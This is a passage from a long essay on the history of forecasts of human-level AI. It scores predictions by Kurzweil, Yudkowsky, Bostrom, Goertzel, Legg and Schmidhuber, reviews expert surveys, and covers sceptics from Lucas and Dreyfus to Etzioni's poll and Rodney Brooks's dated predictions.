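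Neither Kapor nor Kurzweil expected machines to learn as much from text alone as they have. People have written so much about pain, food and embarrassment that a language model can discuss them convincingly without a body, at least for a while. Jones and Bergen's trials therefore count against Kapor's argument. Kurzweil still hasn't won the bet on the strength of those trials, because their longest games lasted fifteen minutes. The bet's two-hour interviews give a skilled judge far more time to catch a contradiction or test whether the candidate can learn something new.

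The bet is still open in December 2026. In October 2025, 525 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. A smaller group there estimated that an AI would first pass a long, adversarial Turing test in May 2029, only months before the deadline, with a range that extended to 2033. If the bet's test is about as hard as that one, 85% looks too confident. Someone also has to organise the trials, though the rules provide for a final session in 2029.

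### How well his other predictions did

Kurzweil cites his record as a reason to trust him, and several people have checked it, with widely varying results. Most of the checks cover what *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted for 2009, in fields from computers and schools to medicine and war.

| Who scored the predictions | Year predicted | What they scored | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
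| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 statements | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 171 statements | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 statements | About 24% |
| Luu | Various | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |

Kurzweil's first score comes from *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a critical article in IEEE Spectrum by the science journalist John Rennie. The second comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). There he counted 115 predictions as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, 17 as partly correct, and three as wrong.

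Stuart Armstrong, the lead author of the 2014 study of famous AI predictions, wanted judges with no stake in the answer. *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* describes how he divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a different random order. The volunteers marked each statement as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Armstrong told them to allow Kurzweil until 2011, to give him no credit for ambiguity, and not to mark him down for obvious predictions. The nine volunteers made 531 judgements, of which 42% were true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*. In a second group, recruited through a volunteering site, 30% of judgements were true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

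In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, which did considerably worse. Volunteers made 3,078 judgements, about half of them plainly "false". Five predictions about virtual reality, including one that phone calls would routinely have three-dimensional images, were rejected by every volunteer who judged them. The volunteers thought the most accurate prediction was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

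Much of the gap between Kurzweil's scores for his own predictions and other people's scores comes from how they read his words. He predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and counted this as true because people carried music players in their shirt pockets. He also counted as true his claim that three-dimensional chips were "commonly used", though Rennie found that they were still a niche product. An investor who relied on the ordinary meaning of these predictions in 1999 would have lost money, so the volunteers' reading is more useful for judging a forecaster.

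The score also depends on how the predictions are counted. Armstrong's list had one statement that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel and another that local roads were still mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so a single failed idea counted as half a success. A judge who required every part of a prediction to be right would mark the pair wrong, and such strictness can lower the total to 10 or 20%. Kurzweil's own score fell by eight points within a year, when he divided the same book into 147 predictions instead of 108.

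A good score is hard to define. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for claims this specific, but admitted he had no proper way to calculate chance. Luu scored several futurists by one standard, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the British futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. By comparison, Kurzweil's 7% is poor but typical for a futurist.

When Kurzweil was wrong, he usually expected change too soon. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. He thought the gain at the time was "almost a half a year" annually, but by Luu's figures it was 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. A commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Several of his 2019 predictions about speech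 recognition and translation came true in the few years before 2019. If that pattern holds, his record is a stronger reason to doubt his prediction for 2045, which requires people to merge their brains with machines, than his prediction of human-level AI by 2029.

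## The first AGI and AI safety researchers, 1996 to 2012

Some people who read Moravec and Vinge in the 1990s wanted to act on their forecasts. Many of them met on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for future technology discussed life extension, molecular machines and superhuman AI. Some hoped to build a generally intelligent machine, and others came to worry about what such a machine would do.

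The first AGI researchers and the first AI safety researchers were often the same people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI, and only later made safety its main concern. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran AI companies, worked for a time as its director of research. Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had once worked for Goertzel, won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Researchers in this group at first predicted a single year for the arrival of human-level AI, but by 2012 most of them gave probabilities.

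### Yudkowsky's target dates

Yudkowsky (1996) was 17 when he announced his essay *Staring Into The Singularity* on the list. He assumed that computing speed doubles every two years and asked what would happen once AIs were doing the research. One version of the essay gives 2021 as the year when computers would match the brain's raw power. Two years later the machines would be twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together would take four years, which puts infinite speed in 2025. Solomonoff had found a similar infinity in 1985, but he had included the cost of the machines. Yudkowsky's version assumes that only the speed of thought limits research, but a chip factory takes time to build however fast its designers think.

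In September 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that AI researchers would need until 2020 if he wasn't running things, but that he would like to have it done by 2005. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) he set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, and warned that this was "not the most likely date". He set this deadline because he expected nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, to become capable of destroying humanity, and he wanted a benevolent superintelligence to exist first. In 1999 he had guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. That guess was wrong, so the reason for the deadline no longer held.

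In 2001 the institute did forecast that its AI would surpass people "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", although this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess had been 2008 to 2015, and that he had moved both ends outwards until an arrival outside them seemed unlikely. People who build a range this way tend to stop too close to their first guess. This range ended six years ago.

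The plan was also wrong about the method. Yudkowsky thought a mind would need an enormous amount of brilliant, original programming, and he rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Language models are much closer to the idea he rejected. But he also proposed that AI should first make money by helping programmers write and debug software, which is now one of its main commercial uses.

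Yudkowsky has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person". By December 2004 he was calling his former belief that superintelligent machines would inevitably be benevolent a mistake. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, complains that Yudkowsky's accounts of his early errors are mostly about this one, and that he has never publicly taken his failed dates into account. Garfinkel admits he cherry-picked the examples, and Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he wrote some of them. Yudkowsky's defenders add that a forecast labelled "only a guess" isn't very confident. That is fair, but a missed forecast with that label still counts as a miss.

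### Bostrom's case for the first third of the century

Nick Bostrom took part in the same discussions. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century:

1. The brain performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The lower figure is Moravec's. For the higher one, Bostrom multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and five binary digits per signal.
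2. If computers keep doubling in power every twelve to eighteen months, the fastest will reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.
3. Neuroscientists will learn enough about how the brain is wired and how it learns for programmers to build a network that learns as an infant does.
4. Once a machine reaches human level, faster hardware and further work will soon take it beyond.

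The second step was right about both the lower and upper figures. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in 2005, and the supercomputer Summit passed 10<sup>17</sup> in 2018. The third step was half right. Neural networks did learn a great deal, but their designers took little from detailed studies of the brain.

Bostrom added a postscript to keep this paper from being read as a prediction of superintelligence by 2033. He wrote that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that, all things considered, he put the probability by 2033 below 50%. The paper should therefore not be counted as a failed prediction if superintelligence has not arrived by then.

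### The name AGI and Goertzel's ten years

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on the military dangers of new technology, but few people noticed. Around 2002 Goertzel was looking for a title for a book of papers about thinking machines, and Legg suggested the same phrase. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2007. They wanted a name to separate their goal from ordinary AI research, which by then was mostly about single tasks. Legg remarked in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew still left the term out of their papers because they feared other academics would think them cranks.

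Goertzel's best-known forecast is the title of a 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". People remember the ten years without the condition in brackets. He meant that AGI was possible by about 2016 if society put serious money and effort into it. Society didn't, so strictly speaking the forecast was never tested.

Whether Goertzel's condition excuses his forecast depends on how much difference money makes. In a survey at the 2009 AGI conference, he and two co-authors asked participants to imagine $100 billion a year of extra funding, which moved their predicted dates by only a few years. Several thought that so much money would slow the field down by turning scholars into administrators, and many thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. If they were right, trying harder would not have produced AGI by 2016. But AI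 companies now spend more than $100 billion a year, mostly on computers, and their models have improved largely because of it. Funding probably did matter, as Goertzel's condition implied, but that doesn't justify his estimate of ten years.

### Schmidhuber's outlook for 2031

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist whose group developed an important kind of neural network, made a longer-range prediction in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2006). He expected computers to become a thousand times faster every decade, and practical learning programs to merge with a new mathematical theory of ideal learning. He predicted that by 2031 this would produce fairly general problem-solvers that surpassed "most if not all humans in many domains of commercial interest". He called this a trivial prediction because so many experts would agree with it.

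Schmidhuber's forecast of computer speed is behind schedule. He expected computers to become at least a million times faster between 2006 and 2031, and a thousandfold gain per decade would make them about 30 million times faster. At the seventeen-month doubling time seen since Moravec's 1997 calculation, they will be only about 200,000 times faster. His forecast about problem-solvers looks better. Most people can't program or translate between languages at all, so a machine that does both well already exceeds "most" of them. Exceeding all of them is harder, and he didn't make clear which he meant.

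Schmidhuber also offered a bolder date, about 2040, based on a pattern in history. He counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of eighty years. Writing appeared 64 lifetimes before that date, printing in China 16, and the first commercial computers and spacecraft one. These events belong to a series in which each interval is half the previous one, so the series converges on 2040.

He then gave two reasons not to believe this. He was born in 1963 and could not expect to live long past 2040, so he had a motive for finding the pattern. Memories and history books may also overrepresent recent events, a weakness that Kurzweil's lists share.

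### Legg's curve

Legg reviewed his prediction at the end of each year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, from December 2009, he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and that sceptics would deny it when it came. This time he tried to be more precise. His most likely year was still about 2025, but his average was 2028, and he was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036. The average was later because he had noticed that he gave some probability to the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic.

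Legg thought computer power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more. He predicted a supercomputer capable of 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second by 2020, and Frontier reached that speed in 2022. He thought the main question was whether researchers would find the right algorithms. He was then working among neuroscientists in London, and the brain's system for learning from reward already looked to him like a sensible design for an AGI. He considered the cortex, the brain's outer layer, the hard part, and guessed that deep neural networks and related methods would be able to do its job within ten years. He made this guess three years before deep learning won a famous image-recognition contest. He had chosen the right family of methods, but no system could do the cortex's job by 2019.

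At the end of 2011 he kept the forecast and expressed it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely year, of 2025, barring something like a nuclear war. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If the median wait is fifteen years, a wait of thirty years or more is exactly as likely as a wait of seven and a half or less. The distribution gives no probability to past dates, and its long right tail suits an invention that might turn out harder than expected.

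The mean and mode fix the rest of the curve. Counted from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean 16. For a log-normal distribution with spread *σ*:

mean / mode = exp(1.5*σ*<sup>2</sup>)

This gives *σ* ≈ 0.37 and a median wait of 14.9 years, which puts the median date almost exactly at the end of 2026. Legg therefore placed about half of his probability on dates that have already passed. If human-level AI isn't here yet, that counts against his forecast about as much as one wrong call on a coin toss counts against a forecaster.

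The curve may understate his real uncertainty. In an interview earlier in 2011, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of existing by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. That leaves a 10% chance of a date after 2050, while the log-normal curve leaves about 0.6%. Even someone who took unusual care over these numbers could give quite different chances of a late date within a year.

Legg also predicted in 2011 that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years. He expected it to have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of them learned, and to solve simple new problems. The closest match was DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play video games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It didn't process sound, and it appeared in 2022, more than two years late.

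He has hardly changed his date since. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now sees an even chance that by 2028 there will be a machine that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects a machine with the full range of human abilities, including the exceptional ones, three to six years after that. The lower standard is easier to fit to his old forecast of "roughly human level", so anyone who scores that forecast in 2028 should decide beforehand which standard applies.

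### Three sets of answers

Between 2009 and 2012, people from these circles also began asking one another for probabilities. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey at the 2009 AGI conference, AGI-09. The 21 participants included six PhD students, four faculty members and a patent attorney, and 17 of the 21 were doing AI research. They estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged about eight), doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing people altogether.

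In January 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled attendees at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, from about 41% of those present. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about machines that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills, and told respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress.

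Alexander Kruel, a blogger who wanted to find out how seriously academics took the risks of AI, emailed experts almost the same question in 2011 and 2012. The interview with Legg was one of 37 he conducted, though not everyone gave numbers.

| Survey | Event | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | Third-grade problems | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| AGI-09 | Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
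| AGI-09 | Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Oxford, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |

The answers varied widely around these medians. In Oxford, the middle half of the answers for a 50% chance ran from 2040 to 2080, with the earliest at 2030 and the latest at 3050. Two people thought human-level machines were impossible.

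All the 50% dates are still in the future, but AI has already reached some of the milestones. By 2023, seven years before the median date for passing a third-grade test, language models were passing far harder exams. One participant had foreseen that this might happen through advances in language processing, without a machine as intelligent as a child. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at least as impressive as most work that wins one. If Claude's part in the proof counts, AI reached the Nobel milestone nineteen years early. Whether AI has passed the Turing test is less clear, because AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that the organisers told people who asked to think of a one-hour test, and the longest games Jones and Bergen ran lasted fifteen minutes.

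A month before IBM's Watson played on the quiz show Jeopardy!, the Oxford poll asked respondents how likely it was to win, and the median answer was 64.5%. Watson won, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.13, a modest result but better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Respondents also named achievements that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. One person's list included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. Anyone who shares that view and thinks the events of November 2026 met that standard should now expect human-level AI by about 2031.

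### Wider ranges

By the end of 2012, the Singularity Institute had stopped naming years for the arrival of AGI. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* summarised a new study of old AI predictions and concluded that the rational response was "to widen our confidence intervals". The institute later added a note that an error in the data had undermined the study. The advice still holds, because forecasters who disagree by decades can't all be right. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, wrote that nobody could be confident that AI would come within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. Yudkowsky's views had changed too, and someone who discussed the question with him in 2014 reported that he didn't expect AGI within twenty years.

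A wide range is safer, but it gains less credibility when it is right. A forecaster in 2012 who spread the probability evenly over the next hundred years would have given each year 1%. Legg's curve gives the year 2028 about 6%, so if human-level AI arrives then, our odds favouring Legg over the other forecaster should rise about sixfold. His curve gives 2060 only 0.015%, so if it arrives then, those odds should fall by a factor of nearly seventy. Legg would lose more credibility by being wrong than he would gain by being right, which is a reason for caution but not for giving every year the same chance.

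### Whether these were independent witnesses

Someone who thinks AGI is two centuries away is unlikely to spend a career on it or attend a conference about it, so the early dates given by AGI researchers partly reflect who joined the field. If a thousand programmers guessed a date at random and only the fifty with the earliest guesses entered the field, a survey of the field would find strong agreement on an early date. That agreement would not be evidence of when AGI will arrive.

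The researcher Carl Shulman raised a version of this problem under Legg's 2009 post, asking how Legg could be 90% sure of an eighteen-year window if equally able people disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI had roughly similar estimates, and conceded that selection bias was quite likely. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both subjects who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, which he thought unlikely to help much with AGI. Legg may have been right about cognitive science, but if we count only people who share our approach as well informed, we will always find that the well informed agree with us.

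The surveys drew on the same circles. Müller and Bostrom mention in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that Bruce Klein, who belonged to both Goertzel's company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, ran an online poll in 2007 in which most of 888 respondents expected human-level AI within fifty years. When Sandberg announced the Oxford results, he remarked that people who answer such surveys seem to have "a fairly similar mental model".

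Shared models make a survey less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between forecasters is 0.5, 35 of them are equivalent to about 1.9 independent forecasters. Nobody has measured the correlation in these groups, but people who had all read Moravec and talked to each other for years were surely far from independent.

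None of this shows that their dates were too early. Some people may have entered the field because they had noticed something others had missed, and Legg's early confidence in neural networks looks like an example. The AGI-09 participants played down the value of money that would have gone to people like themselves, so they weren't simply saying whatever would help them. They were probably a very optimistic sample, as AI Impacts says, so we would expect their medians to be too early, but their medians for school problems, and arguably for mathematics, were too late.

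## Predictions that human-level AI was impossible or centuries away

From the 1960s on, people including some leading AI researchers said that human-level AI would take centuries or never happen. The AGI researchers of the 2000s, by contrast, disagreed mostly about which decade it would arrive in.

These sceptics denied different things, so different evidence would prove them wrong. Any human-level machine would refute the claim that no machine could ever match people. To refute the claim that a particular method will fail to produce human-level AI, someone would have to build it with that method. The claim that human-level AI is two hundred years away would be wrong if it arrived sooner. Some people say that a machine could do everything we do without really understanding any of it. That isn't a forecast about ability, so nothing a machine does can refute it.

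### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that no machine could match a human mind starts from a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The librarian Mortimer Taube used it in a 1961 book against AI, the philosopher J. R. Lucas developed it in a paper the same year, and the mathematician Roger Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It goes roughly like this:

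1. Take any consistent formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems) that includes ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, which amounts to "this system cannot prove G".
2. If the system proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove G false, which would be a contradiction. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, and so G is true.
3. A computer running a program is equivalent to a formal system, so every computer has a sentence of this kind that it can't prove.
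4. A human mathematician can follow the reasoning in step 2 and see that G is true.
5. So for any machine there is something a human mind can do and the machine can't.

The standard reply is that step 4 claims too much. The reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody could check this for a program as complicated as a human-level AI. People also have similar limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert, though this doesn't make Lucas less intelligent than other people.

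Armstrong and colleagues find that the argument also tacitly assumes a real program behaves like an ideal reasoner that instantly proves everything its axioms imply, which neither real programs nor people do. Muehlhauser makes a simpler objection to Taube, that if the brain can be intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem, a machine should be able to as well. Penrose's answer to this kind of objection was that the brain relies on physical processes no computer can simulate, but this idea has won little support.

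Even if Lucas's argument were sound, it would imply very little about what machines can do. A machine could outperform every mathematician on every problem mathematicians care about and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the argument supports at most a prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. Self-reference hasn't been an obvious obstacle so far. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute Lucas, but it makes it hard to believe that Gödel's theorem prevents machines from reaching human-level mathematics.

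Taube made a more testable claim about translation. He argued that it requires intuition, because words in different languages don't correspond one to one, and that computers can't have intuition. Computers now translate well, whether or not the ability they use counts as intuition.

### Dreyfus on what the programs lacked

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much better case, because he looked at what AI programs had done. According to Brey (2001), the research organisation RAND recruited him to evaluate its AI work, which Newell and Simon led. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

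He found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation, where quick success with easy cases was followed by very little progress. Pattern recognition had been hard from the start. Newell, Shaw and Simon had announced that their chess program was good in the opening, but in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Gelernter, who developed the geometry program, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines were still not doing this in 1963.

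AI researchers called such programs first steps towards the goal. Dreyfus replied that by this standard, anyone who climbed a tree would be making "tangible progress toward flight to the moon". Critics later called the mistake the "first-step fallacy". Dreyfus's reply is a good objection to the founders' belief that harder problems needed only more of the same, but it doesn't prove that a method will fail. The first small rockets didn't get anyone near the moon either, but later rockets did. To expect a method to fail, we need some reason to think it will stop making progress, and Dreyfus looked for one in how people solve the same problems.

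One of Dreyfus's examples is a chess player who says, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended". Something about the whole board drew the player's attention to that piece, a rook, without the player checking every piece in turn. The player started working through moves only after noticing it. Dreyfus called this use of information we aren't attending to "fringe consciousness".

People can also tell what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon improved their logic program by letting it plan with only the essential rules, but they had sorted the twelve rules themselves, eight essential and four inessential, before the program ran. Dreyfus argued that a program that had to sort the rules itself would need another program to plan that job, which would need another, and so on.

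People also tolerate ambiguity, making a phrase only as exact as the situation requires. "Stand near me" may mean pressing up close if we say it to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away if we say it to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

A program that follows explicit rules lacks these abilities, and Dreyfus thought it would fail in everyday situations. A program that bets on horses, for example, can use each horse's age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the outcome depends on the horse being allergic to goldenrod or the jockey having just had a fight with the owner. The program would never finish if it checked every such possibility, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice.

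Dreyfus expected further progress on rote learning and on simple formal problems such as checkers and logic, only a little on complex formal problems such as chess, and none on everyday language or varied patterns. His forecast was excellent for systems built on hand-written rules. Lighthill reached a similar verdict eight years later, and expert systems and Cyc ran into much the same difficulty. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, proved far more accurate than the Dartmouth proposal.

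### What he claimed about chess

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could yet play even amateur chess, which was about right. People often say he thought a computer could never play good chess, but he accepted that a machine could in principle calculate the whole game, and he thought that a person using a machine to work through the moves would be "a formidable opponent".

But Dreyfus also wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines couldn't, because a program has to discard most lines of play to keep the search manageable and will sooner or later discard the winning one. He was right about that, and right that people play chess differently from such programs. But a program that sometimes misses the best move can still beat a player who misses it more often. MIT's MacHack beat Dreyfus himself in 1967, and thirty years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov, mainly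 by the kind of counting Dreyfus had thought inadequate.

### How AI researchers answered

Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously, according to Brey. At MIT, Seymour Papert drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he accused Dreyfus of reviving "the old game of generating curious arguments for and against Artificial Intelligence". In a chapter called "Liars?", Papert asks whether Simon had hidden the difficulties, as Dreyfus had more or less alleged. Dreyfus had also called the published claims about chess "intellectual smog", so it isn't surprising that the people who made them read him unsympathetically. Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus's work could have changed AI for the better if it had been less antagonistic.

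Muehlhauser found that histories of AI differ on Dreyfus, with some portraying him as a badly informed outsider whom the field rightly ignored. Muehlhauser expected to agree with those histories, but after reading Dreyfus's report he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He adds that AI researchers hardly responded, and often misrepresented Dreyfus's arguments when they did. Muehlhauser doesn't explain his judgment in detail, but the later history of rule-based AI supports it.

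### Whether the argument reaches neural networks

Dreyfus wrote that machines able to handle everyday activities "could not be digital computers". Read literally, this was wrong about today's AI, which uses neural networks running on digital chips. Muehlhauser attributes this to loose language, since elsewhere Dreyfus seems to mean only digital computers programmed by the methods of the time. That reading is a little generous. Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle imitate a brain by solving the equations for its physics and chemistry, but he dismissed this as hopeless in practice. He didn't foresee that a much simpler network, simulated on a digital machine, could learn from examples.

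Dreyfus's main example from language shows how much difference learning makes. He quoted Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a specialist in machine translation, who had made up a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. One sentence reads, "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out that the pen is a playpen, because it would have to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens, along with endless other facts. Language models do this easily, without being given a list of facts to search. They learned from text how each word's meaning depends on the words around it, which is close to what Dreyfus said people do.

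AlphaGo's network also picks out a few promising moves, which its search then works through, much as Dreyfus's chess player noticed the rook before counting out moves. His argument is therefore strong against hand-written rules but weak against trained networks. He even wrote that a computer could understand language only if it learned about the world.

Dreyfus and his brother returned to the subject in the 1980s, after interest in neural networks had revived. They contrasted a tradition based on logic and problem solving with one based on statistics and learning. They thought the second had a better chance, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it closely resembled a brain.

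Part of Dreyfus's 1965 criticism may still apply. He thought that digital computers completely lacked the ability to separate the essential from the inessential. When Epoch AI tested models on its own office work in November 2026, they had trouble picking out the important findings, which suggests that they have some of this ability but need more.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he copies out answers so good that they take him for a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

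Philosophers still argue about Searle's Chinese room, but the example assumes that the room's answers are perfect. Searle could make the same argument about a machine that did all the intellectual work people do. So the Chinese room doesn't belong in a list of failed predictions, and it is no reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late.

### Ng's "hundreds of years" and Etzioni's poll

Sceptics' predictions are easier to test when they include distant dates, provided we know what the dates referred to. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963, in an article that Muehlhauser quotes, that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. This was sensible, but it can't be scored because he gave no date.

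Andrew Ng, who had led deep-learning research at Google and Baidu, is well known for putting the danger from AI centuries away. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (Shakirov, 2016) quotes him twice under the heading of predictions for human-level AI. In one quotation he says there might be a chance of "evil killer robots" in hundreds of years, and in the other that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, adding "I don't know". Neither gives a date for human-level AI. A machine could do all our intellectual work without turning evil, so Ng could be right even if human-level AI arrives much sooner. If he did mean that human-level AI itself was centuries away, the progress of the past ten years makes that look very unlikely, though it hasn't yet been proved wrong.

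In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the main American association for AI when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. He used Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows replied, and he published their answers in MIT Technology Review.

| Answer | Dates implied | Number of fellows | Share |
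|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | By 2026 | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 2026–2041 | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | After 2041 | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | None | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni combined the last two rows and wrote that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". That overstates the result, because "more than 25 years" was the only choice for someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 as well as for someone who expected it in 2500. The question was also about machines far better than the best people, which many researchers would expect some time after human-level AI, so a fellow could have answered "more than 25 years" and still expected human-level AI in the 2030s.

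All 80 were right that superintelligence would take more than ten years. We can't judge the 54 who said it would take more than 25 years until 2041, unless superintelligence arrives first.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Of the sceptics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, has made his predictions the easiest to check. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled seven more of them slightly early, which left 19 open.

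Brooks's predictions have mostly held up. He said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and people called him a pessimist. In 2025 their share was below 8.5%. "No earlier than" predictions are easy to get right, but other people were publicly predicting the opposite. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that circulated in 2017, mostly from executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

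His clearest miss is also about cars. He expected no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city before 2032. Waymo now runs one in San Francisco that he says "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He objects that the cars rely on remote staff when they get stuck. During a power cut in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. This reliance affects the cost of the service and limits what the cars can do alone, but passengers still get a taxi with no driver in it, much sooner than he predicted.

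Brooks also grades himself rather generously on language models. He had predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling that prediction, though he admits he had no idea what the new thing would be. But language models are a form of deep learning, as is clear from his own account of how they work. He has a better claim to credit for predicting that conversational programs able to keep track of a long context would be in use by 2025.

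He has sometimes been too optimistic when he gave a latest date as well as an earliest one. For example, he expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business have paused their flights.

His longest estimates are the ones people are likeliest to quote about human-level AI:

- An AI with a continuing existence, in which no day repeats another, at the level of a mouse: no earlier than 2030.
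- A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog: no earlier than 2048.
- A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's existence as a six-year-old understands it: not before 2050.

These dates are for something other than human-level AI as defined at the start. An AI could do a lawyer's or a mathematician's work without being anything like a dog, or like Brooks's mouse, which no one had built by 2026. The prediction about a six-year-old's understanding will be hard to score, because Brooks asked for a robot with a "real idea" of what other people believe and want but didn't specify a test for it. Chatbots already discuss these things more fluently than any six-year-old.

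## Forecasts in the first years of deep learning, 2012 to 2019

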